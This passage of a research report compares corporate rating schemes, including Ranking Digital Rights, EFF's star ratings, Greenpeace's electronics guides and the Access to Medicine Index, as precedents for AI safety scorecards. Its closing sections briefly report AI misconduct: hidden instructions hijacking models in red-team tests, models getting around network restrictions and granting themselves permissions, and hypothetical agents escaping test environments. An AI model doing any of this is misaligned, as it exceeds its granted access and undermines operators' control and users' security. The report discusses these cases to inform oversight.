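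The telephone companies improved mainly in governance. The Emirati company e& gained more than 20 points there, partly because it disclosed more clearly how it oversees human rights. But Ranking Digital Rights' *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps among telecom* (2026) found the companies less open about shutdowns and government censorship than four years earlier. Only three of the 12 published any figures on government orders to block websites or accounts. This fits the general finding that companies respond to ratings where improvement is easy. A company can easily describe a board committee, but publishing censorship orders may anger a government that controls its licence.

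A company can climb RDR's ranking while submitting to less outside scrutiny. In 2024–25, MTN and Vodafone both left the Global Network Initiative, which independently assesses how its members carry out their human rights commitments. Its assessors could examine conduct that RDR can't see.

### Long gaps and changes of host

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) published no Big Tech edition between 2022 and 2025, during which time ChatGPT appeared and Twitter changed owners. It published no ranking of telecommunications companies between December 2022 and June 2026. Even new editions are somewhat out of date when they appear. RDR's *Telecommunications companies* (2026) gives 31 August 2025 as the cut-off for the 2026 scores, almost ten months before publication. X published a transparency report in September 2024, too late to count in the April 2025 edition.

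RDR also changed its institutional home twice. It spent its first decade at New America, a think tank, and moved on 1 January 2024 to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on sustainability. Ford Foundation's *World Benchmarking Alliance Foundation* (2023) records a $200,000 grant to integrate RDR there. About two years after the move, Ranking Digital Rights' *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* announced its independence, with the non-profit Superbloom Design as its fiscal sponsor, the organisation that provides its legal and financial home.

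Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) has outlived many scorecards and later received what it calls a major award from a data breach lawsuit, so the moves don't prove that the index is failing. But its host affected which companies it graded. RDR dropped Yahoo in 2025, despite Yahoo's comparatively good past results, because the company's private-equity ownership didn't fit the Alliance's selection criteria. RDR takes no corporate money, which protects its independence from the companies it grades but makes it rely on grants and donations. If an AI scorecard missed three years for similar reasons, it would skip several generations of models.

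### How many changes the index caused

MacKinnon told DW Akademie that 17 of the 22 companies in the index had made changes between 2017 and 2018, and that "many of them" had responded directly to their evaluations. RDR used the same method in both years, so the improvements didn't come from changes to its questions. But the 17 may include companies that improved for reasons other than the index. The EU's data protection law (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, and MacKinnon said that many of the disclosures it required were very similar to those in the index.

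An independent evaluation in the summer of 2018 gives a better idea of how many changes RDR caused. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Impact*, the evaluator interviewed representatives of 12 companies, and eight said their companies had made changes to match RDR's indicators more closely. One of the 12 worked for a company that RDR hadn't ranked, so the interviews are evidence that the index led to changes at seven or eight of the 22 ranked companies.

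The true number could be higher, because 11 ranked companies gave no interview. If those companies responded to the index at the same rate as the others, the total would be between 14 and 16. That estimate is probably too high, since companies that care about the index are more likely to discuss it. The interviewees were also describing their own employers, and some of the changes might have happened anyway. If one accepts what the interviewees said, about a third of the ranked companies is a reasonable minimum, but there is no firm basis for a higher figure.

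Individual cases help to fill the gap:

- MTN published its first transparency report and cited RDR as a key source of the standards it followed.
- Telefónica carried out all three recommendations from its 2019 report card.
- Etisalat (now e&) and Ooredoo published privacy policies after RDR had criticised them for years for not having any.

MTN's report is the clearest case because the company itself credited RDR. Telefónica's response is also unlikely to be a coincidence, since the recommendations were specific.

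Nearly all of these changes concern what companies publish. Etisalat could have written a privacy policy without changing how it handled anyone's data. MacKinnon accepted in 2015 that the index doesn't examine undisclosed conduct, and said other researchers should investigate it. In her view, disclosure is a minimum that makes it easier to hold companies accountable. She argued in 2018 that a company that can't tell its users what it is doing may need to fix its business, so demanding disclosure might also change conduct.

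There is less evidence that this happens. The strongest possible example is Google's decision to abandon FLoC, a system for targeting adverts at groups of people with similar browsing habits. Ranking Digital Rights' *10 Years of RDR* says that a shareholder proposal helped inform the decision. But privacy groups and rival browser makers had also criticised FLoC, so it is unclear how much RDR influenced the decision.

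Campaigners can use the results to put more pressure on companies, but the companies don't always answer. In October 2019, Access Now asked each of the 24 companies then in the index to improve in one area. Only ten had replied publicly when Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Stepping up to the challenge* reported on the campaign.

The size of the index may also limit its influence. In Ranking Digital Rights' *Using Data to Support Social Movements* (2022), Lauren Kogen, the media researcher who evaluated the index in 2018, reports that many of the 14 civil society organisations she spoke to wanted to use the data but didn't know how. They were often small and overworked, and the Big Tech scorecard had 58 indicators covering 43 services. But that detail also lets a children's charity and an election monitor each find evidence for their own cause. Kogen suggests training campaigners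 to compare companies on a single question, which doesn't require advanced mathematics.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's stars

In the first edition of "Who Has Your Back", in 2011, EFF awarded companies a star for each of four practices: telling users about government demands for their data, publishing information about those demands, fighting for users in court, and supporting stronger privacy laws in Congress. EFF later added stars for requiring a warrant before handing over the content of messages and for publishing the company's guidelines for police.

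| Edition | Criteria | Companies with every star |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Six, on government demands for data | 2 of 18 |
| 2014 | The same six | 9 of 26 |
| 2015 | Five, with three of the old criteria merged into one star | 9 of 24 |
| 2017 | Five, including one for basic best practice | 9 of 26 |
| 2019 | Six, on censorship | 1 of 16 |

Apple went from one star in 2013 to all six in 2014. The criteria were the same in both years, so Apple must have changed its policies or its public positions. EFF can't claim all the credit, because newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance in June 2013, a few weeks after that year's edition. The leaks gave technology companies a strong commercial reason to show that they resisted the government. EFF had given them a short list of ways to do so, which may have influenced what they did even if the leaks were the main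 reason they acted.

The leaks also exposed a weakness in the star ratings, which covered only what EFF could verify in public. Secrecy orders prevented companies from discussing many government demands for data. Google had just earned five of the six stars when a leaked document named it as a source for PRISM, a secret programme through which the National Security Agency obtained users' data. Google denied giving the agency direct access to its servers.

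A company could also protect its users well and earn few stars. In 2015, EFF gave WhatsApp one star out of five, after giving the company a year to prepare. In 2016, WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption for all its users, so it could no longer read their messages or hand over the contents. EFF still gave it only two stars in 2017. EFF awarded stars mainly for policies, such as published guidelines for police, even though encryption did more to keep messages from the government.

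The star for fighting in court was also unfair, because a company might never have received a demand worth challenging, or might have fought one under a gag order. EFF warned readers not to count a missing star against a company, and dropped the criterion in 2015. Its last American editions, in 2018 and 2019, assessed how platforms remove content instead. The change made sense because most companies had already adopted the basic privacy policies, but it meant that later scores couldn't be compared with earlier ones.

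### Greenpeace on chemicals and electricity

In August 2006, Greenpeace published its first "Guide to Greener Electronics", which gave 14 phone and computer makers a score out of ten. Greenpeace mainly wanted companies to remove certain toxic chemicals, especially PVC plastic and brominated flame retardants, and to take back old products for recycling. It updated the guide every few months at first, so companies that improved could soon get a better score. Lenovo rose from last place in the first edition to first place in April 2007.

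Apple scored 2.7 in the first edition and disputed both the score and the criteria. Greenpeace responded with a campaign called "Green My Apple". In May 2007, Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, published an open letter promising to eliminate PVC and brominated flame retardants by the end of 2008. He also complained to shareholders that Greenpeace rewarded companies for distant plans instead of for what they were doing.

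Jobs had a point, because a company could earn credit for setting a date. Greenpeace partly dealt with this by deducting points for broken promises. In 2009, for example, it penalised HP, Dell and Lenovo for retreating from commitments to remove the same chemicals by the end of that year. Such a penalty would suit AI scorecards, since a developer that weakens a pledge to pause should lose the credit it earned for the pledge.

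Apple removed most of the chemicals from its new products over the next few years, so its products changed as well as its policy. The ranking alone probably didn't cause this, because Greenpeace was also running a publicity campaign aimed at Apple's customers, and European law was already restricting some hazardous substances in electronics.

In June 2008, once companies had adopted the early demands, Greenpeace added tougher criteria to the guide, including some on energy and climate. Only Sony and Sony Ericsson still scored more than five. Regular editions stopped in 2012, and Greenpeace published a final edition in 2017, with letter grades for 17 companies. Its campaigns had meanwhile shifted towards the electricity that data centres use.

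"Clicking Clean" graded internet companies on how openly they reported their energy use, their commitments to renewable power and the power they bought. Greenpeace first used that title in 2014, after similar reports in 2011 and 2012. For the 2012 report, Greenpeace had to estimate the consumption of an Apple data centre in North Carolina because Apple hadn't published it. Greenpeace estimated 100 megawatts, and Apple replied that the site would use about 20 at full capacity. An error of that size could badly distort a company's grade, but the dispute also got Apple to release the figure.

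Amazon likewise said that Greenpeace had relied on inaccurate data when it criticised the company's cloud business in 2014. Later that year, Amazon committed to running that business entirely on renewable energy in the long term. Facebook had made a similar commitment in 2011 after a Greenpeace campaign that lasted almost two years. Falling prices for wind and solar power made these promises easier to keep. In the 2017 edition, the last to cover the industry worldwide, Apple, Facebook and Google got an A, while Amazon's cloud business got a C.

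### When every company passes

A scorecard with a few clear criteria can bring quick results. An engineer at Lenovo could see which chemical to remove, and a lawyer at Apple could see which policy to write. Meeting a single criterion also raised a company's score a lot. Each of EFF's six stars made up a sixth of the total, while going from zero to full marks on one of RDR's 58 indicators would add only 1.7 points out of 100 if they counted equally.

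But yes-or-no criteria stop separating companies as more of them pass. If *k* of *n* companies meet a criterion, it distinguishes *k*(*n* − *k*) pairs of companies. With 26 companies, there are 325 pairs:

- if 13 companies pass, the criterion separates 169 pairs
- if 23 pass, it separates 69
- if all 26 pass, it separates none

In 2017, every company EFF rated earned the star for basic best practice. This was a success for EFF, which wanted all companies to adopt those policies, but the star no longer helped customers choose between companies.

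RDR avoids saturation by giving partial credit and asking many questions, some of them very hard. No telephone company scored above 57% in 2026. As a result, its index is harder to use, and each improvement earns a company less credit. A scorecard could combine the two designs by publishing a few headline criteria for the public, with detailed scores underneath for specialists.

AI scorecards will probably face saturation soon. Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index have published full safety frameworks, so a yes-or-no question about frameworks would distinguish the companies in 20 of the 36 possible pairs, the most that any yes-or-no question can. If new laws lead the other four to publish, the question will no longer distinguish any of them. A rater can then ask a harder question, such as whether an outside auditor has confirmed that the company follows its framework.

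A rater should keep checking a criterion even after most companies meet it, because companies can stop meeting it. By 2017, transparency reports were so common that EFF counted publishing one as part of basic best practice. X then published none in 2022 or 2023, and RDR recorded the lapse because it still checked for them. An AI rater could make a published framework a condition of any grade above a D. A company would then get little credit for having a framework, but would fall to a D or lower if it withdrew it.

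## Rating drug companies on access to medicines

Ranking Digital Rights scores companies only on what they publish. Drug companies also give the Access to Medicine Index confidential information, so the index can cover a company's plans to supply a medicine still in trials.

Wim Leereveld, a Dutch entrepreneur, set up the Access to Medicine Foundation in 2003. It published its first index in 2008 and its tenth on 10 November 2026. Its *Methodology for the 2026 Access to Medicine Index* lists six funders, none of which is a drug company: the British and Dutch foreign ministries, the Gates Foundation, the Helmsley Charitable Trust, the Wellcome Trust and Stewart Investors, an asset manager.

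The 2026 edition ranks 20 large companies that develop new medicines, the same 20 as in 2024. It covers what they do about 84 diseases, conditions and pathogens in 113 low- and middle-income countries. The foundation chooses the diseases mainly using other organizations' data. For example, it includes every disease that the World Health Organization (WHO) classes as a neglected tropical disease, and the ten infectious diseases that cause the most lost years of healthy life in these countries.

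### Who decides the criteria

The foundation revises its method before each edition. For 2026, its staff checked which of the 32 indicators still separated good companies from bad ones, and which questions companies had answered poorly. They then consulted more than 80 organisations and experts, including the ranked companies, governments, charities and investors. In July 2025, a committee of 14 experts settled the remaining disagreements and approved the method. Its members included a WHO official, the head of South Africa's medicines regulator and an adviser to the drug industry's global association, the IFPMA. The foundation published the method in October 2025 and trained the companies to use it in November, a year before the results came out.

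A company that helped write the criteria can't easily dismiss a low score as unfair, but a rater who seeks consensus may have to drop awkward questions. The index used to assess how much of sales staff's pay depended on sales targets, because large bonuses can tempt them to oversell medicines. The foundation removed this measure in 2026, partly because people couldn't agree on what share of pay would be appropriate. The foundation also considers whether companies can feasibly supply the data, which is sensible but gives them some influence over what the index measures.

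### From evidence to a score

| Area | Weight | Indicators | Example of what earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance of access | 15% | 6 | Managers' incentives depend partly on access goals |
| Research and development | 30% | 6 | Medicines in trials have plans for reaching poorer countries |
| Product delivery | 55% | 17 | The company applies to sell new medicines where the disease burden is highest |

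Some indicators score companies on commitments, such as a public statement supporting governments' right to use flexible patent rules for public health. Others score transparency, such as disclosing research spending, or performance, such as reaching more patients. In 2026, the foundation dropped three indicators because most or all companies already met them. One covered having a company-wide access strategy, and another covered having a policy on planning access during research. If a company abandons such a policy, the remaining indicators on practice should still show it, but only later.

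The foundation describes this as a shift towards outcomes, but it stopped asking companies to measure or set goals for patients' health. An outcome in the index is therefore usually the number of patients who receive a medicine rather than whether their health improves.

The foundation scores companies on their access plans, and expects one for every medicine from Phase II onwards, when researchers usually begin to test whether a drug works in patients. The plan should go beyond registration, which is official permission to sell the medicine in a country, to include measures such as setting affordable prices, securing supplies or licensing other manufacturers. The company submits evidence for each project, and the foundation verifies the data before scoring it. Some details of unreleased medicines stay confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the whole assessment.

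Suppose a company has ten such projects. Four have full plans, three have plans only for registration, and three have none. Under a simplified scoring rule that gives one point for a full plan and half a point for a registration-only plan, the company gets 5.5 out of 10, or 2.75 on the index's five-point scale. The company could truthfully say that 70% of its projects have access plans, but it gets 55% of the available points because three of those plans cover only registration.

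If the six research indicators counted equally, each would make up 5% of the overall score. Raising this one from 2.75 to 5 would add 0.11 points, nearly twice the gap between fourth place and joint sixth in 2026.

### Results in 2024 and 2026

GSK came first in every edition of the Access to Medicine Index until 2024, when Novartis overtook it after coming fourth in 2022, according to Swissinfo's *Corporate efforts to expand access to medicine stumble*. Novartis scored 3.78 and led by only 0.06. The Medicine Maker's *Analyzing Access* (2024) notes that both companies had scored higher in 2022. The table gives selected results from the Access to Medicine Foundation's *Index ranking*.

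| Company | 2026 rank | 2026 score (out of 5) | 2024 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novartis | 1 | 3.86 | 1 |
| GSK | 2 | 3.73 | 2 |
| AstraZeneca | 3 | 3.28 | 5= |
| Sanofi | 4 | 3.17 | 3 |
| Bayer | 5 | 3.15 | 10 |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | 6= | 3.11 | 8 |
| Roche | 6= | 3.11 | 11 |
| Pfizer | 8 | 2.96 | 4 |
| Johnson & Johnson | 13 | 2.26 | 5= |
| AbbVie | 20 | 1.29 | 20 |

The 20 companies scored an average of 2.59 in 2026. Small differences in rank often mean little. For example, Astellas, Eli Lilly and Daiichi Sankyo, in 17th to 19th place, were only 0.02 points apart.

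The 2024 edition found that the industry's overall performance had declined since 2022. According to Down To Earth's *Pharmaceutical companies need to step up to reach patients in LMICs*, companies had no access strategy in low-income countries for 61% of the products assessed, a slight improvement on 65% two years earlier. Only 43% of clinical trials took place in the countries the index covers, where almost 80% of the world's people live.

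The Access to Medicine Foundation's *2026 Access to Medicine Index* (2026) found a similar gap between middle-income and low-income countries. Companies had access strategies for 74% of the assessed cancer products in lower-middle-income countries, but only 19% in low-income countries. Six companies now run what the foundation calls inclusive business models, which are commercial schemes designed to reach poorer patients. Together these schemes operate in all 113 countries, but companies publish too little detail about individual products to show how much good the schemes do.

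Access planning has improved most over the long run. The share of late-stage research projects with an access plan rose from less than a fifth in 2018 to 69% in 2026. This is a large change in how companies prepare to sell new medicines, but patients have benefited less than these figures suggest.

Among projects for non-communicable diseases such as diabetes that had a plan, 43% of the plans covered only registration, mostly in upper-middle-income countries. Registration makes a medicine legal to sell in a country, but hardly anyone there may be able to afford it.

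The number of projects has also fallen. *Velké farmaceutické společnosti ztrácejí ze zřetele nejchudší pacienty světa*, a Czech report by ČT24 on the 2026 edition, says that companies now have only a third as many projects on neglected tropical diseases as in 2018. If an industry went from 100 projects, 19 of them with plans, to 60 projects, 41 of them with plans, the share with plans would more than triple. But the number with plans would only slightly more than double, and there would be 40 fewer possible medicines.

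Others can also overstate the findings when they repeat them. The 2024 edition reported that 14 of the 20 companies had policies to plan for access from Phase II onwards. IFPMA's *Innovation Development Access Pathway* (2026) restated this as 70% of companies having access plans for all products in clinical development. The original finding was about policies rather than actual plans, and it excluded Phase I trials.

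### Whether the index changed companies

Companies pay attention to the index. Boehringer Ingelheim's *Sustained Health Equity Progress Lifts Boehringer To Rank 6th* (2026) came out on the same day as the ranking and publicised the company's rise from 13th place in 2022. When Novartis took first place in 2024, its chief executive said the ranking reflected the company's "fundamental commitment" to getting new medicines to patients (Williams, *Novartis takes the top spot in 2024 Access to Medicine Index*). The foundation also meets the ranked companies after each edition to discuss what they could improve.

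Investors have also offered support. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 147 investor signatories that together manage over $22 trillion. That figure covers all the assets they manage, not the amount they invest according to the index, and signing a statement requires very little of an investor.

A company could give the index more force by tying pay or borrowing costs to its score, but the best-known financial commitment of this kind is tied to a company's own targets. In 2020, Novartis sold a €1.85 billion bond whose interest rate would rise by 0.25 percentage points if the company missed targets for reaching patients in poorer countries. The extra interest would be about €4.6 million a year, or roughly 0.01% of Novartis's revenue. Missing the targets might embarrass Novartis, but the extra interest alone would hardly affect its decisions. Companies earn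 credit in the index for tying managers' incentives to access goals, so the index may have encouraged such schemes.

The Access to Medicine Foundation's *20 years of the Index* calls the index a catalyst for change and says many practices it encouraged have become standard. It is plausible that the index contributed, particularly to the spread of access plans, because the foundation told companies exactly what it wanted and kept asking for it. But HIV campaigners, international health funds and governments also put pressure on companies over the same years. The index covers most of the largest companies, so researchers lack a good comparison group of unranked ones.

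Academic work hasn't settled whether rating drug companies improves access to medicines. *Benchmarking and Transparency* (Lee and Kohler, 2010) studied how drug companies responded to criticism in reports that compared them, and argued that such comparisons encourage companies to compete on social responsibility. Its evidence was the companies' replies, which can show that managers cared about the criticism but not that more patients got medicines.

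### A trial of cheaper medicines in Kenya

The index gives companies credit for access programmes, so it matters whether the programmes work. A review by Rockers and colleagues (2017) covered more than 100 programmes run by drug companies and found published evaluations of only a few.

Novartis Access is an important exception. The programme sold a range of medicines for chronic diseases, including high blood pressure, diabetes and breast cancer, at a wholesale price of $1 per treatment per month. Rockers and colleagues (2019) tested it in Kenya, the first country to receive it, in a cluster-randomised trial that randomly assigned whole counties to the programme. Public and non-profit clinics in four counties could buy the medicines from a non-profit supplier, while those in four other counties could not.

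The researchers collected data from 137 clinics and hospitals and from 639 patients prescribed medicines for these diseases. They followed up with most of them after 15 months. They counted a medicine as available regardless of which company made it.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Amlodipine, for high blood pressure, in clinics | More available (odds 2.8 times as high) |
| Metformin, for diabetes, in clinics | More available (odds 4.8 times as high) |
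| All the programme's medicines, in clinics | No significant change |
| Price patients paid at clinics | No significant change |
| Medicines in patients' homes | No significant change |

Rockers and colleagues concluded that the programme had little effect in its first year. A lower wholesale price may not help patients if clinics don't order the medicine or don't pass on the saving.

The trial covered only eight counties, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from the programme. The odds that a patient had medicines at home were 0.83 times as high in the programme counties, but the confidence interval ran from 0.44 to 1.57, so the programme could have raised or lowered those odds substantially. It might also have done better later. A Novartis subsidiary paid for the study, which makes the disappointing result more credible, and Novartis deserves credit for allowing a test that its programme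 could fail.

The trial shows a weakness in counting patients reached. Suppose a clinic treats 100 diabetic patients with another company's metformin and then switches to Novartis's. Novartis can count 100 more patients reached, but no more people are receiving treatment. The index would give better evidence of access if it gave extra credit to companies that let independent researchers compare places with and without their programmes. Requiring such comparisons for every product would be expensive, but a company could afford them for its largest programmes.

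### Objections to the index

Companies supply much of the evidence about themselves, which is the most obvious objection to these ratings. The foundation verifies what they submit, and for some indicators it has outside evidence, such as court rulings on corruption or unethical marketing. It also wants companies to publish the equations and assumptions behind their patient numbers. These checks should catch many errors, but they are less useful when a company leaves out a programme's failures, because analysts may not know what is missing.

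A ranking can also make companies in a weak industry look good. Boehringer Ingelheim announced that it performed above average in all three areas, but the average overall score was only about half the maximum. The foundation partly addresses this by publishing scores as well as ranks and by criticising the industry as a whole. In 2024 it said that companies were not moving fast enough (Green, 2024, *Some progress, but Big Pharma not moving fast enough to deliver access*). Journalists and company press offices can still quote only the rank.

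Some people would like the index to put more weight on prices and patents, because a patent lets a company keep cheaper copies of a medicine off the market. Their objection is stronger for prices. The foundation's main indicators for individual products measure whether a company considered people's ability to pay and how many patients it reached, and neither requires a particular price. The foundation says a good strategy depends on the product and the country. That is reasonable, and companies often don't control pharmacy prices, but the index could still compare the prices they charge wholesalers.

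Patents get more attention, with five of the 29 indicators covering patent policy or licensing. These five would make up about 15% of the overall score if the indicators within each area counted equally. But the one on patent policy relies on a public statement. A company could publicly support governments' right to override patents in some circumstances and privately lobby against any government that tries to do so.

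### Why drug companies are easier to rate

The foundation has unusually good conditions for rating companies. It covers only 20, so its analysts can examine each in detail and meet its staff. These companies also have much of the power to improve access to medicines, because they decide where to register new ones and whether to let other manufacturers make them.

Few people object in principle to supplying effective medicines to patients in poor countries, and the WHO and other bodies already publish lists of the diseases that matter most. Medicines regulators judge whether a drug is safe and effective before it goes on sale, so the foundation can concentrate on who gets the drug.

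Much of this can be counted. A medicine is either registered in Kenya or not, and a company knows how many packs it has shipped there. Estimating patient numbers requires more assumptions, but an analyst can at least ask for the calculation.

Companies also have good reasons to share private data. The index can earn them favourable publicity, and many of the improvements that would raise their scores are in countries that contribute little to their profits. A company risks much less by lowering a price in Malawi than in the United States. Companies might be less cooperative if the index threatened their most profitable markets.

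Finally, steady public and charitable money has let the foundation publish ten editions in 18 years without charging the companies it ranks. This advantage may be the least secure. The foundation warns that governments and other donors are cutting back on global health, and two of its six funders are foreign ministries.

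## Where the precedents fail to fit AI developers

To apply a result from an older rating to AI, one has to identify the features that produced it, show that AI developers share them, and check that nothing else about AI would cancel the effect. A general resemblance isn't enough. Drug companies and AI developers both employ thousands of scientists, but that isn't why drug companies began to plan access to their medicines. The same test applies to failures. Issuers' fees inflated credit ratings, for example, but the AI Safety Index charges companies nothing, so that failure doesn't carry over to it.

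Six features explain much of how well the older ratings worked.

| Feature | Why it mattered to an older rating |
|---|---|
| Many companies | Researchers could test KLD's marks against pollution at hundreds of companies |
| An audience with power | Deans followed the law school rankings because applicants and employers did |
| Slow change | Factories change slowly enough for a yearly rating to stay roughly current |
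| Frequent feedback | Defaults show credit agencies which of their grades were wrong |
| Evidence that is safe to publish | Anyone can read a factory's toxic emissions figures without endangering the public |
| Cheap improvements | Some factories cut emissions by maintaining equipment more carefully |

### Nine companies

With only nine companies, a statistical test could confirm that an index works only if the index is very good. But a rater can get to know nine companies well. A rater with 2,000 working days a year could spend 222 of them on each of nine companies, but only about two-thirds of a day on each of 3,000. In 222 days, an analyst can read every safety document a developer publishes, interview former staff and go back with questions. The Access to Medicine Foundation takes roughly this approach with its 20 companies.

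The small number of AI developers therefore makes a rating hard to validate, but not hard to do well. It also gives each company more power over the rater. MSCI would lose little information if one retailer stopped answering its questions, whereas an AI rater that lost OpenAI's cooperation would know much less about one of the industry's leaders.

### Whether investors can act on a grade

Until recently, most investors couldn't buy shares in the leading AI developers, so they had little use for a safety grade. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June. Investors can also buy shares in Z.ai and in the parent companies of Google DeepMind, Meta's AI business and Alibaba Cloud. Only OpenAI, DeepSeek and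 Mistral remain private.

OpenAI expects to go public in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI has cut a private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Investors can evidently affect OpenAI's fundraising, but there is no sign that a safety grade influenced them.

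Who controls a developer now matters more than whether the public can buy its shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A trust set up to protect the company's mission elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust. Founders also hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta. A shareholder who dislikes a company's safety grade can sell, but can't make the company change.

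Investors selling their shares would probably hurt Anthropic only a little. If a bad safety grade had cut its offering price by 2.4%, about the size of the effect found after MSCI downgrades, the offering would have raised about $1.9 billion less. Anthropic already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. But it has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, so it may need investors' money again, which would give them more influence than they have today.

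Investors may also care about different dangers than safety raters do. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* treats misbehaving AI as an operational risk that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost trust. This single-materiality view leaves out most of the harm a catastrophe would do to other people.

The founders' control could also protect safety, because impatient shareholders can't force them to release a model early. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models, and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that Anthropic will slow development only if the whole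 industry does. An investor can't tell from these statements what Anthropic would do if safety required a long delay and its competitors refused to wait.

A stock market listing also helps raters because investors can sue a company that misleads them in its prospectus. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms. An outside rater could hardly have worked out that figure, and can now ask other developers for theirs.

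### Customers, staff, insurers and governments

Business customers have more direct power than shareholders. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months, or roughly $8.3 billion. More than half of the Fortune 500 each paid it at least $100,000 over a year, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says most of OpenAI's revenue also comes from businesses (UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*).

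These customers have good reason to use ratings of failures that would hurt them. In Gray Swan's tests, hidden instructions took over Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time (iAfrica). A bank choosing a model to read its customers' emails would want to know that, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a developer with a better plan for superintelligence.

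Staff are hard to replace, and some would refuse to work for a developer they thought reckless. But many own shares, and at Anthropic most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the bulk of their shares. An engineer who publicises a bad grade or a safety failure during that time could lower the value of her own shares.

Insurers could charge badly rated developers more or refuse to cover them, but many currently avoid covering AI. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer that excludes AI has no use for a safety rating. These exclusions may be temporary; National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares the situation to insurance against cyberattacks, where exclusions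 came first and specialist policies followed. Anthropic also discloses that insuring its directors is becoming more expensive (Sellers, 2026, in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), so a rating that insurers trusted might save it money.

Governments have far more power than any of these groups. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security (Future of Life Institute). OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request while officials assessed the model, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). No scorecard has had a comparable effect. But the government was concerned about what the models could do, and it could find that out itself. Scorecards may be more useful to governments that cannot do this.

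### Two editions a year

*Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal, covered the latest AI Safety Index on 8 July 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day. It had released the first version of its Astra model by October, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists GPT-6.2 Astra among the new models of mid-November. That is at least three major releases in 19 weeks, about nine and a half weeks apart on average. At that pace, a rater that publishes every 26 weeks would miss two or three OpenAI releases between editions.

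Anthropic released models about as fast, with Fable 5 in June, then Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 by November. When its shares began trading on 19 November, the evidence behind its grade was 169 days old.

ESG ratings and corporate accountability indices also go out of date, and much of what the institute grades concerns the company rather than a particular model. A whistleblowing policy that was good in June, for example, is probably still good in November. The delay matters most for the grades on risk assessment and current harms, which depend on tests of particular models.

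### Why nobody can calibrate a rating of extreme risk

A forecaster is well calibrated if events that she gives a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time. Credit agencies publish letters instead of percentages, but anyone can count the defaults in each grade. Suppose an agency puts 1,000 borrowers in a grade that should have a 2% annual default rate. About 20 should default in a year, and if defaults are independent, the number will rarely be below 11 or above 29 by chance. If 40 default, the agency learns within a year that its ratings were too generous.

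Now suppose an AI rater wants to show that developers with an A have less than a 0.1% chance each of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If *n* company-years pass without a catastrophe, the highest yearly risk *p* that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is given by

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that the yearly risk of a catastrophe at a company is below 0.1%, a rater needs about 3,000 company-years without one, which would take 333 years with nine companies. Five years without a catastrophe at any of them would rule out only a yearly risk above about 6.4%, which is far too high to be considered safe. These figures also assume that the risk stays constant, although each new model may change it.

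Credit agencies have a milder form of this problem at the top of their scale. AAA borrowers rarely default, so the agencies have little evidence about how safe they are. The AAA mortgage securities of the 2000s were also new, and many of them failed together. They are a discouraging precedent for ratings of extreme AI risk, but a closer one than ordinary bonds.

A rater could instead estimate the risk of catastrophe from near misses. Suppose AI agents escape from test environments ten times a year. The yearly risk is about 1% if one escape in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe, but 0.01% if one in 100,000 does. Good records would show how many escapes happened but not how often an escape leads to a catastrophe, so two raters with the same records could still disagree about the risk by a factor of 100.

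Calibration is more realistic for lesser harms, such as data leaks and break-ins by AI agents, which happen often enough for a rater to count them. A rater should publish its grades for those harms separately from its opinion on catastrophes, so that accurate grades don't lead readers to trust the opinion more than they should.

### Evidence that could help attackers

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 a run. Publishing the full evidence before software companies had fixed the flaws would have helped criminals use them. Publishing the questions used to test models on biological weapons poses the same problem.

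A rating can rely on confidential information, as the medicines index does. But outsiders will never be able to repeat some parts of an AI assessment, even if the developer is willing, because a leaked attack could hurt strangers, whereas a leaked plan for a new drug mainly hurts the company that wrote it.

Developers can still publish a good deal. Gray Swan reported that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which is useful to know even without instructions for causing harm. Anthropic told investors that models had got around network restrictions and given themselves permissions they didn't have. The need for secrecy also doesn't justify hiding who can stop a release or when outside testers first saw a model.

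### Safeguards that competitors can undercut

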